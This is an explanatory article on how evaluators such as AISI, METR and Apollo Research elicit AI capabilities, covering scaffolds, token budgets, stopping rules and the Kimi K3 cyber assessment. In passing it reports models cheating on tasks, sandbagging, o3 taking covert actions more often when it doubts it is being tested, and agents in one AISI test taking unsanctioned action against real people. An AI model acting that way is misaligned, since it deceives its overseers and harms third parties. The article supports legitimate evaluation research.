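# How the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators draw out the capabilities of AI models

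## The evaluators and the problem of elicitation

Capability elicitation means drawing out what a trained AI model can do. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, performs better or worse depending on its instructions, the software around it and how much text it may produce. Governments and AI companies use test results to judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards or should stay unreleased, so it matters how hard testers try to draw out its capabilities. The organisations that do this work include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart CAISI, the nonprofit METR, and the companies Apollo Research and Irregular.

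Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how much a model's score can depend on the program it runs in. Researchers at Princeton University tested it on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an AI agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and has to install whatever the code depends on, run it, and answer questions about the results. On the Princeton leaderboard, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists scores of 33% inside a general-purpose agent program and 42% inside CORE-Agent, the program the team used for this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then submitted a setup that ran the same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. The score rose to 78%, and the run cost $87, compared with $169 for the CORE-Agent run. The team then corrected some grading errors by hand, which raised the score to 95.5%,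 and declared on *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's page for these tasks, that the benchmark was solved.

The rise from 33% to 78% came from changing the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, look at the result and act again. The model itself stayed the same. The last step, to 95.5%, came from correcting the grading rather than from elicitation, because the automatic grader had marked some of Opus 4.5's correct work wrong. Claude Code is not the better scaffold for every model. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% with it, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Code*, and 51% with a different one. Anyone who had looked at the table before Carlini's run would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at this work than Opus 4.1.

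Compute can matter as much as software. Evaluators usually set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may process and produce in one attempt at a task. Tokens are words or pieces of words. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, tested models on hacking exercises under a range of budgets and reported the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million.

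AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes methods beyond scaffolds and budgets, including prompting a model to plan or to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. An evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers that training sets. The protocol cites research in which elicitation raised performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

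The elicitation gap is *S\** − *S*, where *S* is the score an evaluator measured and *S\** is the score under the best elicitation that someone could apply. Nobody observes *S\**, so later work can only set a lower bound on the gap. Carlini's run showed that the gap for the CORE-Agent result was at least 36 percentage points, leaving the grading corrections aside. *S\** also depends on who does the eliciting and what they can spend. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, takes what a well-motivated actor could achieve as its standard, and the institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near that level.

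### Two ways to be wrong

Most problems in a capability test lower the score. The model misreads an ambiguous instruction, a tool crashes, or the public product's safeguards make the model refuse a question it could have answered. Some failures are specific to one combination of model and scaffold. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR ran Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, the same combination that had done so well on the Princeton tasks. One task allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, and in several runs the agent used up most of them with an automated script without printing the results, so it learned nothing from them.

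Tight token budgets produce a more systematic error. AISI found, on its own hacking tasks and on METR's software tasks, that an agent tends to need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that many evaluations report performance at a single restrictive budget, so an apparent limit of the model may come from the test. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

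If evaluators underestimate a model's capabilities, the developer may release it with safeguards suited to a weaker model. Outsiders with more time or a better scaffold may then find the capabilities that the evaluators missed, possibly long after the test. AISI lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods among the events that might justify testing a released model again.

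Evaluators can also overestimate a model's capabilities, though this gets less attention. If an evaluator rewrites the prompt until the model solves a set of tasks, then reports the score on those same tasks, part of that score comes from fitting the prompt to them. The standard remedy in machine learning is to improve the elicitation on one group of tasks, the tuning set, and report the score from another, the evaluation set. Public tests can also inflate scores, since models may have seen the questions during training. In an interview for FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI gave this as a reason for governments to hold their own tests.

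A model may also cheat at a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its environment, and so appear to have an ability it never used. Every model that AISI had checked for cheating by July 2026 attempted it. Generous test conditions can inflate a score too. If the evaluator tells the model after each attempt whether its answer was right, the score applies only to users who have a similar way to check answers, and many don't.

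An inflated score can also hold back a useful model for no reason, and it makes the next warning easier to dismiss. It makes sense for a security body to worry more about missing a dangerous ability, and AISI calls avoiding underestimation a key priority. But guarding against underestimation involves more attempts, tuning and feedback, which all raise the score, and some of that rise may be false. A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another prompt or another ten million tokens might have changed the result.

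### Who does the testing

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. Its *About* page describes it as a research organisation in the heart of government. It tests whether models could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack, how well they can act autonomously, and how strong companies' safeguards are. Companies share models with it voluntarily. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that evaluations of the latest generation of models were still under way.

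The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also a government body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has recently changed its name again. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. Its published work on elicitation up to early 2026 carries the older name, CAISI. It focuses on national security, including what models can do in chemistry, and Scale AI worked with it to build a 600-question benchmark on that subject. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The lack of a published report since then is therefore weak evidence that CAISI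 did not run a test.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It is best known for measuring time horizons for software tasks. METR says it has historically focused on what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. It measures this because of the risk that developers lose control of their systems. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would catch them.

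Apollo Research specialises in deception, and studies whether a model will pursue a goal of its own while hiding this from its developer or user. It was formerly a nonprofit under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds money and legal status on a project's behalf. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo has taken money from investors and, alongside its research, is building a product for monitoring AI agents.

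Irregular is a private security company that evaluates models' ability to attack computer systems, using tasks it does not release publicly. It worked with AISI on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026. According to that publication, success on Irregular's hard tasks had risen from near zero to roughly 60%.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a forum in which government institutes compare methods. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the British and American institutes among its founding members, and later dropped "safety" from its name. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten countries besides Britain that have set up bodies resembling AISI.

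### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Elicitation as described so far is part of capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. Much of Apollo's work is propensity evaluation, which measures what a model tends to do. Testing how well a model can do something doesn't show how likely it is to do it.

The two questions call for different test conditions. An evaluator measuring capability wants the model's best performance, so extra prompting, tools and tokens help as long as the successes are real. Measuring propensity means finding out how often a behaviour occurs in circumstances like those of actual use. If the evaluator coaxes the model until it lies, the test shows that the model can lie, but not how often it would have lied without coaxing.

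Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the greatest threat to a propensity result. Apollo and OpenAI measured its effect on OpenAI's o3 model by editing the model's written reasoning and tracking covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the reasoning in which o3 considered that it might be in a test. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This suggests something like an elicitation gap between how the model acts in a test and how it would act if it thought the situation was real. A larger token budget would not close this gap, and a higher measured rate is better only if it is closer to the rate in deployment.

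Apollo's studies of how often models deceive are more fairly judged by whether the model believed the scenario was real, and whether the scenario resembles any real use, than by whether Apollo pushed the model to its maximum. But the organisations do not divide neatly into those that study capability and those that study propensity. Apollo has also shown that models including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are capable of deception, METR has moved some way towards studying propensity, and AISI's work on cheating concerns a tendency that makes capability scores unreliable. Sandbagging involves both, since it is a propensity that makes a capability look smaller.

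### The documents

The evaluators' documents on elicitation serve very different purposes. METR's guidelines of March 2024 advise others on testing for dangerous autonomy. AISI's 2024 paper describes the institute's work in its first year, while its 2025 protocol is a checklist for its own researchers, which it also published. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance that covers only tests a computer can run and score. Apollo wrote its paper with AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, to persuade companies and governments to give evaluators more access. The International Network followed with a best-practice document in July 2026. A recommendation in any of these documents is evidence of what its publisher considers good practice, but readers need the reports of a given evaluation to tell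 whether the publisher followed it.

| Date | Issuer | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | METR | Guidelines for capability elicitation | Advice to developers and evaluators |
| October 2024 | AISI | *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* | Account of its own methods and open questions |
| July 2025 | AISI | *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* | Internal checklist, released publicly |
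| January 2026 | NIST (CAISI) | NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations | Initial public draft; voluntary guidance |
| May 2026 | Apollo Research, with AVERI | *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* | Policy argument |
| July 2026 | International Network | Best-practice document on evaluation | Guidance from a forum of government institutes |

The dates of these publications matter when comparing them. Until late 2025, many models stopped improving early in a long attempt, and extra tokens mostly just raised the cost. The joint experiment by AISI and Irregular found that models released around November 2025 could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those then typical in cyber evaluations. METR's guidelines and AISI's first paper both predate that change.

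## What the score is meant to show

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The evaluator could be using that score to estimate the most that a skilled and well-funded group would get from the model, what the model would manage after a moderate amount of further work, or what a beginner could do with it. The score could also be meant only to rank the model against others. Elicitation that suits one of these purposes can make the score less useful for another. If an expert writes the prompts, for example, the score becomes better evidence about the well-funded group and worse evidence about the beginner.

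### Four targets

AISI mostly tries to measure the ceiling, its word for what a well-motivated actor could achieve with a model. In its elicitation protocol, AISI wrote that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". During one of its cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI then explained that it had allowed internet access and turned off the AI companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally catch hacking requests, to assess the models' maximum capability. Because the public cannot get the models in that configuration, a ceiling score overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the product, but it is the right score for judging how much the safeguards have to hold back. Irregular also looked towards the ceiling in its experiment with AISI on larger token budgets.

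AISI elicits capabilities differently when the worry is harm from an inexperienced person. It wrote in 2024 that the prompts should then reflect that person's limited experience, and that evaluators could take them from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. It keeps more specialised elicitation for cases where the worry is a motivated, well-resourced attacker. AISI also runs human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with a model's help than others do with only existing tools such as internet search. A model could answer every question in a chemistry test and still produce no uplift if a search engine would have served just as well. Uplift studies take too long to cover every subject, so AISI uses them to find out what level of capability should cause concern. It can then track that level with automated tests, though it says these do not mirror real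 use.

METR aims for a score between the performance it observes and the most the model could achieve. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks for a score that represents what people could get from the model with a plausible amount of enhancement after training, such as better prompts, better tools or some fine-tuning. It had several reasons for allowing for this enhancement. Someone might steal the model, or the developer might publish its weights, and others could then train it further. Even if the model stays on the developer's servers, many users will try many approaches. A developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

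METR did not expect evaluators to carry out all of this enhancement themselves. They do some basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures, and may count a failed run as a success if a simple fix would remove the failure. The score is therefore partly a projection, because it can include tasks that the model never finished. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This is weaker than a claim about the most the model can do, because a well-funded group would not limit itself to easy improvements. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

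CAISI has published scores that are mainly useful for comparing models. When it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, CAISI found it the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time, but behind the leading American models and only modestly better than an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1. A ranking like this can be accurate even when elicitation is poor, as long as it is about equally poor for every model and the test conditions don't suit some models better than others.

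Apollo Research asks whether a model can deceive and whether it will. Looking for the most a model can do makes sense for the first question, but none of the four targets fits the second, which is about the model's propensity to deceive.

Government institutes have now agreed on a definition of elicitation that covers all of these aims. The July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines it as bringing out a model's abilities to the level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which need not be the upper bound. Elicitation still matters when the aim is to measure typical performance, because a badly formatted prompt can make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use.

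### The design principles of NIST AI 800-2

NIST's draft guidance calls elicitation "performance optimisation" and weighs it against other aims. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, lists the draft's design principles for a test protocol as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. The International Network adopted the first three as principles and gave elicitation its own section. Comparability, as the Network explains it, means that the results allow meaningful comparison between models, versions of a model or points in time. External validity means that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model, as far as is practical. Cost control means weighing thoroughness against computing costs and staff time.

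These principles conflict. A low setting for reasoning effort, applied to every model, keeps the test cheap and uniform but hides what the models could do with more. Weeks of work on a prompt raise both performance and cost, and few customers would do the same. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, a summary for the trade press, explains cost control by noting that higher reasoning effort can inflate performance. An evaluator looking for the most a model can do would count that higher performance as real capability, because an attacker can use the extra effort too. Leaving it out would make the score too low.

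According to Smith, the draft resolves such conflicts by asking evaluators to first document what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. This suits the draft's wide readership. NIST wrote it for technical staff at companies that build or use AI systems and for outside evaluators, and wants evaluation reports to inform purchasing decisions. A buyer usually has more use for a score that shows how a model performs under ordinary conditions than for one that shows the most it can do. The draft does leave room for security work. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* quotes the draft as saying that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which the draft classes as an emerging practice.

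The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to add reliability as a further principle. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. A business could work around the first agent's known failures but not the second's unpredictable ones. An attacker who can easily try again may not care about the difference, because a single success may be enough. So the choice between averaging all attempts and taking the best of several also depends on whose use of the model the score is supposed to represent.

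### Comparability against best performance

Giving every model the same prompt, tools and scaffold is fair in that no model gets help another lacks, though it can handicap a model that the setup suits badly. On the Princeton tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 led Opus 4.1 by 36 points when both ran in Claude Code, but by only 27 when each ran in the best scaffold found for it.

In 2024, AISI described the problem as a key question for its baselines, the scores of existing models with which it compares a new model's score. Spending more effort on tailoring elicitation to each model gives more confidence about the limits of its capabilities, but it takes time and makes models harder to compare.

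The International Network separates how a model produces its outputs from how the evaluator judges them. In its view, the scoring criteria and graders should always be identical, but the way outputs are produced can vary with the goal. If the evaluator wants to know whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model, the prompts and settings should stay constant. If the goal is to find out what a model can do, each model needs conditions that suit it, because results from a prompt that works badly for a model are little evidence of what it could do with a better one.

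This division is sensible but incomplete. If prompts and scaffolds can differ between models, a fair comparison requires a similar quality of elicitation for each, and nobody has a good unit for measuring that. An evaluator might spend a month on one model and an afternoon on another while grading both the same way. The Network says evaluators should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. It also allows evaluators to refine the grading criteria for open-ended questions after seeing early outputs. If they do, they would have to regrade the earlier models' answers to keep the comparison valid.

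Another difficulty is deciding which conditions to make equal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Both kinds could use up to 2.5 million tokens for each of five attempts at short hacking tasks, and up to 100 million tokens for each attack on a simulated network. But at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, so a comparison at equal cost might give quite different results.

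In that study AISI prioritised comparing models consistently over getting the best performance from each. It found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. AISI acknowledged that it had not tailored its elicitation to each model and had therefore probably slightly underestimated the open models' best performance. It did make at least one adjustment for a single model, repeating tasks that V4-Pro refused until it complied.

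AISI presents the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available to everyone without safeguards. If the open models are better than their scores, defenders have less time than the figure suggests. AISI also noted that it could not tell whether models got stuck partway through the simulated attack because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they could not keep up a long plan. A better scaffold might help with planning, so the open models could gain more from further elicitation if planning was the obstacle.

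### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They used two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The Last Ones, which AISI had also used in its study of open models, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The path through it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

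| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the 76% is the average for a group of top American models that the evaluators did not name. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

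AISI and CAISI used the same benchmark tasks and milestones for every model they compared, and they describe 100 million tokens as the standard limit for The Last Ones. But they deliberately tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards off, to reduce refusals and measure "maximal capabilities". Kimi K3 did not need this because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The different settings made the comparison fairer by keeping refusals from lowering the American models' scores.

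Apart from the safeguards, the assessment does not describe any tuning for any model. It does not state which scaffolds or prompts the testers used, or whether they adapted them to Kimi K3. The testers may have adapted them without reporting it. But under the Network's guidance, published the same month, evaluators should record each change so that outsiders can judge whether a test was fair, and this assessment does not give outsiders enough information to do that.

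The title calls the work preliminary, since the institutes used a small set of benchmarks and ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. They also placed the models on a common scale of cyber capability, on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance at a task would have a chance of about 91% with 400 more points. Kimi K3's position on the scale is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions are based on more tasks from more areas of hacking, so the institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. That margin covers the uncertainty from having few tasks, but not how much a better scaffold would have added to the score.

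The size of the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models on ExploitBench does not rule out poor elicitation as part of the cause. On the Princeton tasks, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points. ExploitBench's tasks are quite different, so this is no reason to expect Kimi K3 to improve as much, and its complete failure at arbitrary code execution suggests a real weakness.

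The assessment's absolute finding is better supported than its comparison. Kimi K3 carried out the whole network attack by itself in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it a foothold in the network. One genuine success is enough to support that conclusion, and better elicitation could not overturn it. The test's design does limit the conclusion, because the simulated network had no active defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms, and contained a path that its designers had put there for the attacker to find.

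AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open models once the weights were public. Moonshot published them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. As of 26 October 2026, AISI's blog listed no further cyber assessment of the model, though the institute may have tested it without publishing the result.

### When a test can put a limit on risk

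Evaluators often want to go from a low score to the conclusion that a model is safe to release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what this step requires. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, treats the testers as stand-ins for the people who might misuse the model, and calls the method "human-bounding elicitation". The argument runs as follows:

1. The test tasks resemble the harmful task, or include easier parts of it, so that evaluators can extrapolate from one to the other.
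2. The testers are at least as good at getting dangerous performance out of the model as anyone who might misuse it.
3. The model and the conditions of its use stay the same for as long as the result is supposed to hold.
4. Therefore nobody who misuses the model will do better than the testers did.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. It requires *S* ≥ *Sₐ* for every adversary *a* with access to the model, where *S* is the testers' score and *Sₐ* is the score that the adversary could reach. Weaker testers might still happen to find the model's best performance, but they would have no grounds for calling their score an upper limit. Evaluators can relax the premise by adding a safety margin *m* and requiring only *S* + *m* ≥ *Sₐ*. They then have to justify the size of the margin, which is hard without knowing how much adversaries could add to the score.

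Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably has more people than all the likely terrorists together, and its members are probably more skilled. Terrorists can also use the better scaffolds and training methods that a whole community of programmers publishes, and no test team can match that community. Redwood answers that the testers can read the same publications, so they stay ahead if they repeat the tests as methods improve. This answer works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a worrying result.

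AISI could plausibly meet the second premise for beginners and lone attackers. It has specialists in the relevant fields, can draw on government knowledge of real threats, and can test some models with the filters off. The case is much weaker for a hostile state or a well-funded criminal group, partly because AISI admitted in 2024 that it was far from the ceiling. Irregular might match many criminals at cyber attacks, but that skill has no bearing on biological or chemical weapons. CAISI has not published enough for outsiders to judge its elicitation of Kimi K3. Newer evaluators with small budgets would struggle to meet the premise, and the International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice for them.

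METR's method relies less on the testers' skill. METR counts easily fixable failures as successes to allow for improvements that others would make later, which works like a safety margin. METR and Apollo also often worry about a different adversary, the model itself. Redwood treats this case separately, because comparing the skills of two groups of people doesn't show whether a model will behave differently in use than it did in the test.

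No evaluator can meet the premises for long with an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, train it further and keep a copy, and the developer can't withdraw it if somebody finds a better method a year later. Redwood doubts that a developer could find testers to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. The July 2026 scores for Kimi K3 are therefore a lower limit on what people will be able to do with the model. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, raises the same difficulty. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had reduced that model's offensive cyber capabilities and planned to publish its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Testing the model as released would show how much weaker it is for someone who simply downloads and runs it. Testers would have to try to undo the reduction themselves to find out whether it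 would hold against a determined attacker.

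## How much effort is enough

Elicitation has no natural end, because a tester can always write another prompt or build another tool. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from October 2025 on AISI's methods, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would add.

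A useful rule for when to stop has to cover which kinds of improvement to try, as well as when to give up on each. Testers could simply stop once another day of work raises the score by less than some small amount, but returns can run out for one kind of work and stay high for another. A tester who kept polishing prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 inside CORE-Agent might well have seen the score settle, and would have missed the large gain from switching to Claude Code. METR wrote a rule covering both in 2024. AISI's 2025 protocol is more about how to run the experiments properly.

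### AISI's checklist

AISI's Science of Evaluations team spent two months in 2025 standardising elicitation experiments across the institute. Existing methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models or tasks, so researchers struggled to build on each other's results. AISI grouped its checklist items under scientific rigour, internal knowledge sharing and craftsmanship.

To make their work rigorous, researchers following the checklist establish a baseline, the score against which they will measure any improvement. They choose a specific type of analysis early, because someone who has tried eight prompts could otherwise pick whichever statistic made the favourite look best. They also run a pilot study, a small trial that can expose a broken task or a bad grader before the full experiment uses up the budget. The checklist also covers two standard problems in machine learning.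 Data leakage, where information about the test reaches the model or the people tuning it, makes scores too high. Distribution shift means that the tuning tasks differ in kind from the test tasks, so a prompt that works in tuning may fail on the test.

Knowledge sharing means common formats, shared documents and reports of negative as well as positive results. AISI's stated reason is to stop researchers from repeating each other's failed experiments. Reporting negative results also helps researchers judge how reliable a technique is. If it helped in two experiments out of ten and the researchers wrote up only those two, their colleagues would think it far more reliable than it is.

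The craftsmanship items in AISI's post come closest to addressing how much effort is enough. Under these items, researchers detect and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its external tools appropriately, and exhaust the prompt techniques that could improve performance, including chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in writing before answering. People keep inventing new techniques, so there is no closed list that would give "exhaust" a fixed meaning. The post doesn't specify how many techniques to try, how many days to spend, or how small an improvement must be before a team may stop. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still evolving, and set up a working group to coordinate them.

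The protocol ties the effort to the kind of attacker, including how much computing power that attacker can afford. AISI also thinks elicitation experiments could help with forecasting, since what a model can do today only with a great deal of help may indicate what later models will be able to do. That would be a reason to put in more effort than any present attacker is likely to manage.

Some of the effort can come from outside the evaluator's organisation. In November 2024 AISI launched a bounty programme for new evaluations and agent scaffolds.

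### METR's rule for stopping

METR published its elicitation guidelines with an example protocol for a whole evaluation. Under the protocol, elicitation is adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score on the test tasks. The word "predictably" makes this standard much easier to meet, because METR does not expect evaluators to rule out that another team trying 100 strategies might find one that brings a large gain within a week.

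The guidelines set out the work in five steps:

1. The testers carry out basic elicitation. They give the model the best scaffold and tools available, including at least a command line, room to reason in writing and some way to manage tasks too long for the model to take in at once. METR also calls for some fine-tuning. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the testers use whichever performs best.
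2. They run the model on a set of development tasks, which serve as the tuning set, and sort its failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs.
3. They work on the most important causes of failure, then run the tasks again and repeat.
4. They stop when they have repaired all the spurious failures and have also addressed every major type of failure. If new types keep emerging, they may stop after addressing the top five causes.
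5. They run the test tasks, repair any spurious failures that appear there, and leave the remaining failures as they are.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, a bug may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. If the model's behaviour is at fault, METR expects that an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake. The mistake should also be consistently in the same direction. Always underestimating how hard tasks are would count as spurious, but a model that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates the difficulty probably has a real weakness.

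Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task. Better scaffolding might still help, but it would take a lot of work to build.

A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix on the current task, but the fix could make the agent worse at other tasks. METR's example is an agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling the agent to hurry would fix that run but might make it careless in others. METR lets evaluators either fix tradeoffs on the test tasks, as they would spurious failures, or try to fix them during development and accept any that remain in the test.

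The "top five" rule limits the search but doesn't guarantee that it will find anything. Testers who make an honest attempt to remove a real failure have addressed it, even if they don't succeed. An outsider can check whether testers followed the rule, which is its advantage over an instruction to exhaust all techniques. Every failed test run needs a summary of what went wrong, and a reviewer can tell from the record whether the cause was new, whether the testers had tried to fix it, or whether it fell outside the five they had worked on.

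### An example with twenty runs

Suppose a model makes 20 runs on the test tasks. It succeeds in 8, fails spuriously in 4, fails because of tradeoffs in 3 and fails for real in 5.

| Treatment of the failures | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every failure as it is | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Count spurious failures as successes | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Count tradeoffs as successes too | 15 of 20 | 75% |

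METR's guidelines permit both 60% and 75%. They also permit other results, because an evaluator can deal with a spurious failure by counting the run as a success, fixing the problem and rerunning the task, or patching the problem and letting the model continue. These methods can give different scores, because an agent that crashed at the third step might have failed at the ninth for a different reason. If only two of the four spurious failures became successes after a rerun, the score would be 50% instead of 60%.

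The score also depends on how testers sort real failures from spurious ones. If a tester mistook two of the real failures for spurious ones, the 60% would become 70%. METR acknowledged that evaluators overestimate the model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixable limitation never shows up as a particular failure they can point to. METR also expected finding and correcting failures at test time to be labour-intensive.

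Most of the guidelines' safeguards against gaming assume that the evaluator wants a low score, as a developer hoping to release its model might. Evaluators can't use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. They may exclude a task if they have specific evidence that the model memorised it. Otherwise, when a success looks suspicious, they may change and rerun the task only if they find a clear bug or if a new trial with people shows that the task is much easier than they had thought.

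Other checks look for signs that the elicitation has failed. Success rates should fall fairly smoothly as tasks get harder, so a low rate on easy tasks suggests a fault in the setup. If one agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a task marked out of ten, it may be crashing, or the instructions may have two reasonable readings. METR also suggests, but does not firmly require, trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Adequate elicitation should get the full score without the password. Evaluators can rarely compare their elicitation with a known answer in this way, although an ability that a developer hid on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one that nobody has thought to look for.

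METR had not yet used the method in a full evaluation, nor had it confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct or behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and the number five has no stronger support.

### METR's later practice

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model from late 2025, partly follows the 2024 guidelines. METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found several failures that looked spurious. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others assumed that the agent could do things its software didn't allow. Under the guidelines, METR would have repaired those runs or counted them as successes. Instead, it kept them as failures in its main result, a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate. As a separate check, it removed seven problematic tasks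 and got 3 hours 28 minutes.

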